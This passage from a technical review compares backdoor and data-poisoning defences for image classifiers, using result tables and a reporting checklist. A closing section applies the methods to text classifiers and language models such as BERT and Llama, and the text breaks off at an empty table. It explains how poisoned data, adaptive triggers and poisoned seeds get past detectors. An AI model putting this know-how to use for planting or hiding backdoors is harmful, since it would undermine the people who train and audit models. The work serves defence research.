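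| Average of these five | 20.3% | 62.6% | 40.7% | 2.3% | 14.0% | 35.0% |

For ASD, the choice of attacks explains most of the gap. These five attacks succeeded an average of 1.3% of the time in Gao and colleagues' tests and 9.2% in Xu and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues' average rises to 45.7% when the six other attacks they tested are included, because five of those six (BPP, two clean-label attacks and two clean-image attacks) succeeded more than 60% of the time.

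The amount of poison probably explains why DBD's results against the label-consistent attack differ. DBD stopped the attack when 1,250 pictures were altered, but the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in both papers that altered 2,500. Zhu and colleagues had also seen DBD fail when this attack used more poison.

Tuning may explain why ABL's results against Input-Aware differ between papers. The attack succeeded 5.1% and 6.3% of the time in the two papers that tried several settings and kept the best, but 83.0% in the paper that reports no search. An experimenter can choose the best setting for each attack by measuring attack success, but a defender without the trigger can't, so the 83.0% may be closer to what a defender would get. Tuning doesn't explain everything, though. Zhao and Wressnegger also tuned ABL, but WaNet still succeeded 55.8% of the time.

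DBD's results against Blend are harder to reconcile. Gao and colleagues measured 0.7% and Xu and colleagues measured 100%, though both poisoned 5% of the data. Other results in these papers suggest that small changes in the set-up can reverse the outcome. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 99.9% on ResNet-18 but only 7.8% on WRN16-1, a much smaller network, at the same poison rate. Gao and colleagues measured 0.7% on CIFAR-10 but 99.9% on traffic signs and 100% on their ImageNet subset.

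The quality of the split accounts for the difference between Zhao and Wressnegger's two networks. With ResNet-18, 11.6% of DBD's trusted half was poisoned, compared with 1.8% for the smaller network. The other two papers don't give this figure for Blend, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened there.

The 0.0% in the CGD tests is the odd result for DBD against Input-Aware. Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 paper on coreset selection also found that DBD failed almost completely, over five runs. Input-Aware's generated triggers may differ between groups that follow the same description. The defence's details matter too. When Zhao and Wressnegger changed only the loss DBD uses to split the data, attack success fell from 83.2% to 53.3%.

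An average hides this pattern of complete success and complete failure. In Xu and colleagues' tests of DBD, six attacks succeeded at most 6.9% of the time and the other five at least 57.8%. The average success rate was 42.7%, which is not close to the rate for any single attack. Adding one more attack would raise or lower that average by about four or five points, depending on whether DBD stopped it.

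### The same accuracy at a different cost

The three papers agree much more closely on accuracy. Networks trained with DBD averaged 91.5%, 91.8% and 91.7%, and those trained with ABL averaged between 87.5% and 88.7%. Yet DBD appears to reduce accuracy by 2.7 points in the ASD tests, by 2.0 in the HARVEY tests and not at all in the CGD tests.

This difference comes from the undefended networks, which averaged 94.2%, 93.8% and 91.7% accuracy. DBD appears to lose no accuracy in the CGD tests only because the undefended networks there were less accurate. The change in accuracy alone doesn't show whether a defence preserves accuracy or the baseline was weak.

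### Running the defence on a clean twin

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose a control for this problem. They train a second network, the twin, with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, and run the same defence on both networks. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses is the defence's own cost. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of the container that a scale subtracts. If A is clean accuracy, the two costs are

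reported cost = A(poisoned network) − A(poisoned network after the defence)

tare = A(twin) − A(twin after the defence)

Their simplest defence, fine-tuning, continues to train the network on a clean set 5% the size of the training set. These are its average results over eleven runs against BadNets on CIFAR-10, at a 10% poison rate:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
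| Poisoned | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 points (reported cost) |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points (tare) |

Fine-tuning therefore barely lowers a clean network's accuracy. How much the poison adds to the loss depends on the comparison. The poisoned network lost 0.88 points more than the twin but ended 2.95 points below it, because it was already 2.07 points behind before fine-tuning. Xu, Xu and Zhu argue that no one can say how much of that initial gap to count as accuracy lost to removing the backdoor, because the answer depends on how the poison lowered the network's accuracy. They print the tare beside the reported drop in accuracy without subtracting it.

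The reported loss of accuracy can also be too low. SAU, a defence that fine-tunes a network to unlearn adversarial examples, lowered the accuracy of the poisoned BadNets network by 1.39 points and that of the twin by 2.70 points.

Most of their twins aren't perfectly clean. BackdoorBench, which supplied the attacks, doesn't allow a poison rate of zero, so they usually poisoned ten pictures out of 50,000. They kept a twin only if the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. When they bypassed the restriction and used no poison, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

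Only experimenters who know which pictures are poisoned can build an exact twin, but a clean network trained separately with the same recipe can often replace it. For fine-tuning and three other stable defences, this substitution added an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For four less stable defences, including ABL, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so an experimenter would have to average over several networks.

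### A learning rate that never falls

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Training normally lowers it towards the end so that the network can settle. BackdoorBench trains most of its poisoned CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs with a gradually falling rate. But for WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, its settings don't lower the rate until epoch 100, when training is already over. BackdoorBench kept this setting from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, when it shortened the runs.

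Xu, Xu and Zhu tested the effect by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the average tare for three defences: fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, which fine-tunes a network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. A negative tare means the twin became more accurate.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
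| WaNet, swapped | falls | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets, original | falls | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets, swapped | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

All three defences bring these networks to roughly 93% accuracy, whatever their starting accuracy. With or without a backdoor, a network that starts at 91.5% gains accuracy and one that starts at 94.2% loses it. Each row covers eleven runs of each defence, and the direction of the change followed the schedule in 131 of the 132 results. The same switch between gain and loss appeared on CIFAR-100 and with a different type of network, although that network's accuracy didn't converge on a single level.

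The unusual schedule is somewhat realistic. BackdoorBench's 2022 paper lists it for WaNet and Input-Aware, two attacks in which the attacker controls training. A defender who fine-tuned such a network would gain accuracy, but from finishing its training rather than from removing the backdoor.

DER, the combined score that Shen and colleagues used, makes the problem harder to see because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Xu, Xu and Zhu calculated DER for five defences on the benchmark's public leaderboard. It counted a gain as zero in 13 of 15 results for the three affected attacks, and in none of 25 results for attacks whose networks had started in good condition.

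The schedule distorts both averages across attacks and claims that a defence improves accuracy. It doesn't change which defence looks best against a given attack, since all the defences start from the same poisoned network. Recalculating DER with a properly trained reference network reversed none of the 28 pairwise rankings of eight defences.

### CGD, ABL and the defences without a twin test

CGD, which fine-tunes a backdoored network with help from CLIP, is one of the affected defences. Xu and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 3.4 points against WaNet and 3.6 against Input-Aware, and they present this as a benefit of finding and unlearning poisoned pictures. Xu, Xu and Zhu ran CGD's published code on their own WaNet networks and twins, with five runs per schedule:

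| Learning rate | Change in the poisoned network | Change in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | +3.69 points | +2.43 points |
| Falls | +1.00 points | −0.41 points |

With BackdoorBench's schedule, the twin gained about two-thirds as much accuracy as the poisoned network, even though it had no backdoor to unlearn. With a falling learning rate, the twin lost accuracy, and the poisoned network's remaining gain could be chance. CGD still reduced attack success to 5% or less in all nine runs where the attack had worked beforehand.

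The affected attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, also raise CGD's average. In Xu and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose by about 1.4 points on average over eleven attacks, and these three account for roughly 60% of the rise. Xu, Xu and Zhu read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and found one other method, TSBD, whose claim not to reduce accuracy depends on these networks. TSBD resets some of a network's weights and then fine-tunes it, and it too improved a clean twin.

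ABL, by contrast, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in 41 of 50 twins. In the BadNets tests, the average loss was 33.2 points for the twins and 9.4 for the poisoned networks. ABL unlearns flagged pictures even when they are clean, but Li and colleagues had measured a loss of less than one point on unpoisoned data, so the damage probably depends on the network and on BackdoorBench's version of the method.

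This matters because a defender usually doesn't know whether a training set is poisoned. If the probability of poison is p, the expected cost of using a defence is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

If one training set in ten were poisoned, ABL would lose an average of about 31 points based on these BadNets figures (0.9 × 33.2 + 0.1 × 9.4).

Among the defences that split the data and then train on it, Xu, Xu and Zhu did not test DBD, ASD or HARVEY. They tried D-ST but dropped it after their first settings failed and longer runs required too much compute. D-BR ruined 45 of 60 twins, but it also lowered the accuracy of the poisoned BadNets networks by about 75 points. Xu and colleagues had measured 91.0% accuracy with D-BR against BadNets at a lower poison rate, so the configuration may be at fault rather than the method.

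DBD, ASD and HARVEY train a network from scratch, so there is no finished network to measure before the defence. The equivalent test is to compare the defence with ordinary training on the same clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger did this for HARVEY:

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | HARVEY | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.87% | 93.79% | 0.08 points |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN16-1 | 89.42% | 88.52% | 0.90 points |
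| GTSRB traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 98.10% | 97.38% | 0.72 points |
| GTSRB traffic signs | WRN16-1 | 97.42% | 96.12% | 1.30 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 58.35% | 57.78% | 0.57 points |

HARVEY's own cost is therefore small, though not always close to zero.

### Training time

The same defences are slow in all the papers. The table gives total training time on CIFAR-10 in hours, but Gao and colleagues published their times in seconds: 3,200 for ABL, 9,990 for ASD and 45,850 for DBD.

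| Method | ASD tests | HARVEY tests | CGD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not reported | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| CGD | not tested | not tested | 0.32 |
| ABL | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| HARVEY | not tested | 0.95 | not tested |
| ASD | 2.78 | not tested | 2.03 |
| DBD | 12.74 | 19.25 | 7.49 |

Multiples of ordinary training time are safer to compare across papers than hours, because the hardware and software can differ. HARVEY took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. DBD took 37 times as long in the HARVEY tests and 27 times as long in the CGD tests. In both the ASD and the CGD tests, about two-thirds of DBD's time went on the stages before its final training, mostly on learning features without labels. DBD's long training time becomes a bigger problem with larger datasets. On Gao and colleagues' ImageNet subset, DBD needed 62 hours, compared with 7.5 for ASD and just over one for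 ABL.

These totals leave out some of the work. Zhao and Wressnegger's figure for ABL covers one run, but they chose its setting from six values. Six complete runs would take about 3.4 hours, more than three times as long as HARVEY. CGD's time excludes training CLIP, which a defender can download, and ASD's excludes finding and checking its 100 clean pictures.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims an improvement should give readers:

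- **The worst attack as well as the average.** The list of attacks should include some that the defence wasn't designed for.
- **The residual poison rate for each attack.** When two papers disagree, this figure shows whether the split failed or the training that followed it did.
- **Accuracy on a clean twin, before and after the defence.** The amount of clean data used matters here too. In one of Xu, Xu and Zhu's tests, Fine-Pruning cost a clean network 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it.
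- **Results from several seeds, including whether the attack worked each time.** If a defence fails in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and five tests still have a 33% chance. The attack can fail as well. With BackdoorBench's settings, WaNet reached 90% success in only 8 of 11 undefended runs, so a single test could credit a defence with stopping an attack that had never worked properly.
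- **Training time, including the search for settings.** The paper should say how it chose those settings, and whether a defender without the trigger could have made the same choice.

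## When the split fails, and how that shows

A failed split often leaves no trace in clean accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger ran D-ST with a small network on six attacks on CIFAR-10. They knew which pictures were poisoned, so they could measure the split itself:

| Attack | Recall | Residual poison rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.3% | 10.0% | 89.0% | 100.0% |
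| Trojan | 8.0% | 9.4% | 88.9% | 98.9% |
| Blend | 7.5% | 10.2% | 87.6% | 99.8% |
| WaNet | 42.3% | 8.4% | 86.3% | 98.8% |
| Input-Aware | 96.3% | 0.7% | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| Label-consistent | 73.8% | 3.7% | 87.1% | 0.0% |

Against BadNets, the network's accuracy was 89.8% without a defence and 89.0% with one, so an owner would see nothing wrong even though the split had missed 93% of the poison. The residual poison rate can also be misleading. The Input-Aware attack worked almost every time with 0.7% of the trusted subset poisoned, while the label-consistent attack failed with 3.7% poisoned.

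A real defender doesn't know which pictures are poisoned, and so can't calculate recall. As a partial substitute, the defender can plant a test trigger in some pictures in a copy of the training set and count how many of them the split flags. A good result is evidence only about similar triggers, though, and many of the failures below come from attacks that differ from the ones the split was built for.

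### Poison that the network learns late

ABL and several other defences rely on a network learning the poisoned pictures before the ordinary ones. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a corner patch and with Adap-Blend. Adap-Blend includes cover samples, which are pictures that contain the trigger but have correct labels. These teach the network to ignore the trigger, so it learns the attacker's rule more slowly.

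Each cell shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the defence flagged, then the share of clean images it flagged. PGRL is the paper's own method.

| Defence | Patch, 5% poison | Patch, 0.3% poison | Adap-Blend, 5% poison | Adap-Blend, 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% / 1% | 2% / 5% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 5% |
| ASD | 100% / 47% | 12% / 50% | 39% / 51% | 33% / 50% |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 100% / 19% | 65% / 36% | 5% / 25% | 8% / 45% |
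| DBD | 99% / 47% | 100% / 49% | 97% / 47% | 100% / 50% |
| PGRL | 99% / 2% | 100% / 3% | 96% / 3% | 86% / 2% |

At a 0.3% poison rate, only 150 of the 50,000 pictures have the patch. ASD flagged half of the clean pictures but only 12% of the poisoned ones, so about 132 of the 150 entered its trusted half, compared with about 75 under a random split. Li and Liu's formula helps explain this. According to the formula, the network takes about three times as long to learn the trigger as to learn the features when the poison rate is 0.3%, the trigger is as strong as an ordinary feature, and the data has 100 such features.

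A backdoor can be strong even when the model learns the trigger late. Without a defence, the patch attack still succeeded 99% of the time at a 0.3% poisoning rate. DBD handled both attacks because it checks whether labels match their images and doesn't depend on the model learning the trigger early, but it also flagged about half of the clean data.

PGRL combines two checks, one for poison the network learns late and one for poison it learns early. The defender needs ten clean images per class and first trains the network on only these for five epochs.

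The first check averages the network's features for the clean pictures in each class to form a prototype. It then predicts each training picture's class from the closest prototype. If the network hasn't learned the trigger, a patched frog labeled "airplane" lies closest to the frog prototype. The prediction doesn't match the label, so PGRL leaves the picture out of that training step.

The second check assumes that the network has learned the trigger, which moves patched frogs away from the clean airplanes. It gives each picture a closeness score q, based on the nearest clean picture with the same label, and turns this into a training weight:

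w = 1 if q > τ, and otherwise w = 2(q − q_min)/(τ − q_min) − 1

Here q_min is the lowest score in the dataset, and τ is set so that 90% of the pictures get the full weight of 1. The others get weights between −1 and 1. A negative weight makes the network unlearn the picture's label, and PGRL sets that weight to zero once the network no longer predicts the label. This avoids the unlimited unlearning that can damage accuracy in ABL.

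The first check alone caught at least 95% of the Adap-Blend poison but at most 5% of the patched pictures. The second caught at least 98% of the patched pictures at both poison rates, but only 7% of the Adap-Blend poison at the 0.3% rate. Together, the two checks kept accuracy above 90% and attack success below 2% in all of the main tests. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 without a defence.

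PGRL also needs a rule that spreads its guesses roughly evenly over the classes. Without it, accuracy against the patch attack fell to 16% and attack success rose to 99%, probably because the early network placed nearly every picture close to one prototype. When the classes are very unequal, Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the even spread with the observed label counts. But those counts include the attacker's false labels, so they would favour the target class.

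### Correct labels and unaltered pictures

Xu and colleagues tested defences on three clean-label attacks that altered half of the target class. They also tested two clean-image attacks, FLIP and GCB, at a 5% poison rate. CTRL, which Guo and colleagues call Freq, is a clean-label attack that adds a faint high-frequency pattern. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | ABL | DBD | ASD | CGD |
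|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | pictures | 0.4% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| CTRL | pictures | 2.4% | 57.8% | 89.3% | 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | pictures | 5.2% | 98.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FLIP | labels | 99.6% | 1.6% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| GCB | labels | 100.0% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

ABL stopped the clean-label attacks but not the clean-image ones, and DBD did the reverse. CGD uses both early learning and labels that don't fit as evidence, and it stopped all five attacks.

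DBD learns features without labels, but if the trigger is a pattern of stripes on airplane pictures, the stripes and the airplane still appear together. Guo and colleagues argue that training without labels can therefore tie the trigger to the content of the target class. In their CIFAR-10 test at a 5% poison rate, DBD flagged 30% of the pictures poisoned by the CTRL attack and 51% of the clean ones.

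ASD failed against SIG and CTRL, which both leave the airplanes easy to recognise. This fits the earlier suggestion that ASD stops the label-consistent attack because the distorted airplanes have high losses.

Accuracy is a weak warning sign here too. With ASD, it was 92.2% against SIG, compared with 93.6% for the undefended network. Checking the labels of flagged pictures doesn't help either, because they are correct. A defender can instead look for a shared pattern among the pictures that the network learned unusually early. ABL's version of this signal works against all three clean-label attacks, but accuracy with ABL was only 82% to 88% in these tests.

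ASD's meta-split may explain the gap between DBD and ASD on the clean-image attacks, though this is an untested inference from how the methods work. The meta-split marks a picture as trusted if a copy of the network learns its label slowly. FLIP puts no trigger in the training pictures, so the loss on a dog labelled "cat" may fall as slowly as the loss on a hard clean example, and ASD would then mark both as trusted. DBD ranks pictures by the loss itself, so it would flag the mislabelled dog picture.

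Running ASD without its meta-split would test this explanation. The explanation fits GCB less well if GCB's false labels follow a feature that the pictures share, because the copy could learn that feature quickly.

### Auditing labels with features that never saw them

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 and found that only 1,500 false labels were enough to make a network classify 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. They asked whether a defender with no clean labels could find the false ones before training.

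They applied the same check to several sets of features. It looks at the 20 training pictures most similar to a given picture and counts how many have a different label. They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an attack that makes the network classify triggered dogs as cats, the results were:

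| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same type of network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The poisoned network's features are almost useless because training has fitted them to the false labels. The last row shows that features learned from labels are not weak in general, but it is only a control, since a defender with correct labels wouldn't need the audit.

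Their most successful audit compares a picture's DINOv2 features f with the average features μ of each class:

score = max over classes c of (f · μ_c) − f · μ_y

Here y is the given label. A high score means another class fits the picture much better than y. To limit the influence of false labels, the audit recalculates each average after leaving out the 20% of the class furthest from it.

Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious pictures and trained new networks. They compared their audit with SPECTRE, which looks for statistical outliers in the poisoned network's features. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

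| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE, 10,000 pictures deleted | DINOv2 audit, about 3,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 89.5% / 99.7% | 90.9% / 1.0% | 92.2% / 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | 89.3% / 94.7% | 89.1% / 51.3% | 91.9% / 24.3% |

Even a clean network classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the backdoor accounts for about 18 of the remaining 24 percentage points of attack success. The audit also left attack success at about 24% for two other pairs of similar classes, car to truck and cat to dog.

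A better detection score didn't always produce a safer network. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit (0.959 versus 0.951). But after the same number of pictures were deleted, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% in the matching run of the audit. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while deletion depends only on the pictures at the top.

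These results come from one dataset, one type of network and one working trigger. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. Its features place similar objects so close together that a nearest-neighbour comparison classifies 96.3% of the pictures correctly. It might perform much worse on medical scans or satellite pictures, as CLIP did on house numbers.

### Poisoned seeds

Gao and colleagues also tested ASD with poisoned pictures among its 100 seed samples. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

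| Poisoned seeds | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

With one more poisoned seed, Blend and the label-consistent attack went from almost no success to almost complete success. Accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. The sudden change probably comes from feedback. Once the network has learned the trigger from its seeds, other poisoned images have low losses, so ASD adds them to the trusted subset and strengthens the backdoor. Gao and colleagues report one figure per case, so the limit on poisoned seeds could differ with another set of seeds.

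If nobody checks the seeds, four of them could well be poisoned. In the running example, half of the pictures labelled "airplane" are poisoned, so ten seeds drawn at random from that class would include five poisoned ones on average, with an 83% chance of at least four. A person checking the seeds would easily notice a frog labelled "airplane", but might miss a slightly distorted airplane.

The safest response is to take seeds from a source the attacker couldn't reach. A defender who can't do this could run the split several times with different seeds and compare the flagged subsets. If the subsets differed greatly, the defender would have reason to inspect the seeds again, but similar subsets wouldn't prove that the seeds are clean. PGRL also depends on clean data, in its case 100 pictures. Guo and colleagues tested it with as few as ten, which lowered accuracy from 92% to 87%, but they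 didn't test it with poisoned pictures.

### Unequal classes

Many real datasets, unlike CIFAR-10, have far more pictures in some classes than in others. A network tends to be less certain about rare classes, so their clean pictures can look unusual. Statistics for the whole dataset also mostly describe the common classes. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured in *RPP* how this imbalance affects detectors. They shrank nine of the ten classes and poisoned pictures from these small classes, with the large class as the target. The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with recall followed by the false positive rate in each cell.

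| Detector | Largest class twice the size of the others | Largest class 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| ABL's early-loss detector | 21% / 3% | 1% / 1% |
| Activation Clustering | 37% / 18% | 15% / 2% |
| Confusion training | 75% / 13% | 4% / 6% |
| RPP | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% |

A detector can flag too much or too little. In a test on handwritten digits, SCALE-UP, which checks whether predictions survive changes to the pixel values, flagged 84% of the clean pictures when the largest class was 100 times the size of the others. At 200 times, it flagged almost nothing, clean or poisoned. A defender could easily mistake an almost empty flagged subset for a sign that the data is clean.

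RPP scores each picture separately. It adds random noise to the picture three times and averages the largest change in any class probability:

score = (1/3) Σ max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + noise)|

Noise tends to change the prediction less for a patched picture, because the trigger still works. RPP flags pictures that score below a threshold taken from 100 clean calibration pictures. The threshold was about 0.5 on balanced data and 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, so a fixed threshold would have failed.

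The first of the method's two mathematical guarantees limits the false positive rate to α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen error rate and n is the number of calibration pictures. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the limit is about 6%. The measured rate was often higher and reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in choosing 100 pictures, so some condition of the guarantee probably didn't hold. One possible reason is that the network had trained on the inspected pictures but not on the calibration pictures, which could make its predictions for the inspected pictures more stable.

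The second guarantee says that RPP will detect a poisoned picture if the trigger is large enough:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)]

‖δ‖ is the overall size of the trigger's changes to the pixels, σ is the noise level and p is the probability of the target class when the trigger is present. ζ is an upper limit on the picture's score, p̄ is an upper limit on how often the network chooses the target class for the noisy picture without the trigger, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee assumes that noise lowers the target class's probability for a triggered picture. Lin and colleagues estimate ζ from the calibration pictures because they can't calculate it directly.

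A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check this condition. The guarantee also applies only to detecting single pictures and doesn't cover the safety of a network trained on the remaining data. With the most unequal classes in the table, RPP missed 29% of the poison on average, which could easily be enough for a backdoor.

### Unlabelled pictures can still carry the attack

A network can also end up backdoored when the split succeeds. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) gave a network 250 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and poisoned only the unlabelled data. This is equivalent to a split that puts all the poison in the flagged subset. Their attacks still reached an average success rate of up to 96.9%.

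The networks were trained with FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that, like UDA, learns from guessed labels and altered copies of each picture. FixMatch uses only confident guesses. An attacker can't choose the label but can influence the guess through the picture's content. A correct guess for a patched airplane then restores the link between the patch and that class.

The trigger has to survive the alterations, and Connor and Emanuele used a conspicuous one to study a bad case. The guessing mechanism is the same in DBD and ASD, but the networks also had far fewer labelled pictures than those defences use, so the 96.9% doesn't apply directly to them.

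Guo and colleagues report that the Victim and Beneficiary method failed against CTRL even though its filter had flagged all the poisoned pictures. The model may have relearned the backdoor from guessed labels, but the Victim's corrections should have limited this, so the cause remains uncertain.

If an attack returns when the flagged pictures are added, the defender should delete them or use a more reliable source of labels. In the CTRL test at a 5% poison rate, deletion would also have removed 41% of the clean pictures, because the filter had flagged them too.

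### Tests by a defence's own designers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Gao and colleagues built a trigger intended to make the losses of poisoned pictures fall slowly, so that ASD's meta-split would place them in the trusted set. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time with ASD.

They suggest that the attack failed because they had designed the trigger on a separate clean network, and its effect on the losses didn't carry over to the network that ASD trained. If so, the poisoned pictures may never have had the intended losses, and we can learn little from the test about an attack that does fool the meta-split. SIG and GCB, which weren't designed to evade ASD, succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests.

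The adaptive attacks on CGD that succeeded at most 2.4% of the time each tried to evade only one of its two scores. Xu and colleagues didn't report an attack that evaded both.

Lin and colleagues tried two ways of evading RPP. With a weaker trigger and a 10% poison rate, recall (the share of poisoned pictures RPP caught) fell from 99.7% on balanced data to 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others. With a mixture of false and correct labels on triggered pictures, recall fell from 90.0% to 59.7% over the same range, although they describe RPP as robust to this attack.

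Dey and Islam gave the attacker their own scoring code. Their best audit then found only 1.4% of the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of them. Evading the audits also weakened the attack. When the defender deleted 5% of the data, attack success fell by only four or five points, to between 14% and 24%. Switching to the audit that the attacker hadn't targeted didn't clearly help.

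The designers of a defence choose which attacks to try and how much effort to put into them, and they have little reason to keep trying once an attack fails. A failed attempt shows only that one attack didn't work. Tests by an independent group with time to improve its attacks would be stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues announce an adaptive attack on PGRL but report no results for it.

### Symptoms and responses

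Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table suggests what to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The split misses a faint or rare test trigger that the defender planted | The network learns the poison late | Use PGRL, or another detector that compares pictures with clean references |
| Pictures learned unusually early have correct labels and share a pattern | Clean-label attack | Use early-learning scores or CGD, and don't rely on removing labels |
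| Many labels don't fit their pictures, but the pictures share no visible pattern | Clean-image attack or accidental label errors | Check the labels with features that never saw them, such as DINOv2's |
| Different seeds produce very different flagged subsets | Poisoned or unrepresentative seeds | Inspect the seeds and replace them from a separate source |
| The split flags almost nothing, or flags most of a rare class | Unequal classes | Count flagged pictures by label and set the threshold with clean pictures from a similar mix of classes |
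| A planted test trigger works only after the flagged pictures are added without labels | The network's guesses restore the backdoor | Delete the flagged pictures or get labels from a more reliable model |

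## Applying the method to text classifiers and language models

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a fixed list of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, so many of the ideas developed for image classifiers also apply to it. The trigger can be a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, or an unusual sentence structure that the attacker creates by paraphrasing. Language models that generate text are harder to handle because each training example pairs a prompt with a whole response, so there is no class label to remove.

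### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the image defences train a network from random weights. Text defences usually start from a pretrained model, such as BERT or Llama, which has already learned general language from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on the task.

After fine-tuning, poisoned and clean texts can be easy to tell apart in a model's deeper layers. Hu, Ding and colleagues tested this in *DUP* on film reviews, using models that had learned a backdoor from data that was 20% poisoned. With a rare word as the trigger and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their detector had an AUROC of 0.51 when it used the first half of the layers, no better than guessing. It reached 0.90 with the second half and 0.94 with the three layers that best separated the ordinary classes.

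Paraphrase triggers were harder to find. On BERT, the detector missed 44% of the paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. The tests don't include a model trained from random weights, so they don't show how much of the separation comes from pretraining.

### Denoised Product-of-Experts

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Denoised Product-of-Experts (DPoE), which combines backdoor defence with noisy-label training. DPoE trains two models together on every text with its given label, rather than splitting the data. The shallow model consists of only the first few layers of the pretrained model, so it tends to learn simple triggers and little else. The main model is the full network, and the defender keeps only this one.

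For each text, DPoE multiplies the two models' predictions:

p̂ = softmax(log p + β · log b)

Here p is the main model's list of class probabilities, b is the shallow model's, and β sets how much the shallow model counts. For class k, this is the same as

p̂ₖ = pₖbₖ^β / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ^β

The training loss is −log p̂(y), where y is the given label. Its gradient pushes up the main model's raw score for y in proportion to 1 − p̂(y), so the main model learns little from a text whose label the shallow model already predicts.

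Suppose an attacker adds "cf" to a negative review and labels it "positive". These invented figures use β = 1:

| Has the shallow model learned the trigger? | Shallow model's probability of "positive" | Main model's probability | Combined probability | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With β = 2, the push in the second row falls to 0.004. Trapping and Removing later used a side branch for the same purpose but averaged the two predictions instead of multiplying them.

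The false label still has some influence on the main model, so DPoE adds one of four denoising methods:

- R-Drop runs each text through the network twice with different units switched off, and trains the two predictions to agree.
- Label smoothing moves a little of the given label's probability to the other classes.
- Symmetric cross-entropy is the loss that DBD uses for its split.
- Re-weighting gives less weight to texts that the shallow model classifies with high confidence. This is the closest DPoE comes to a flagged subset.

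A defender also has to choose β without knowing the trigger. After a training run, Liu and colleagues build two small test sets from the suspect data. The first serves as a proxy for poisoned data and contains texts on which the shallow model is almost certain and the main model has low confidence. The second contains texts with the opposite pattern and serves as a proxy for clean data. A good β gives the main model low accuracy on the first set and high accuracy on the second. This avoids tuning on the real attack success rate, but it works only if the shallow model has learned the trigger.

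The DPoE experiments used BERT on film reviews (SST-2, two classes), offensive tweets (OffensEval, two classes) and news topics (AG News, four classes). The poison rate was 5% for word and sentence triggers, and 20% for paraphrases and for a mixture of all three types. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, averaged over these four attacks.

| Training method | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
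|---|---|---|---|
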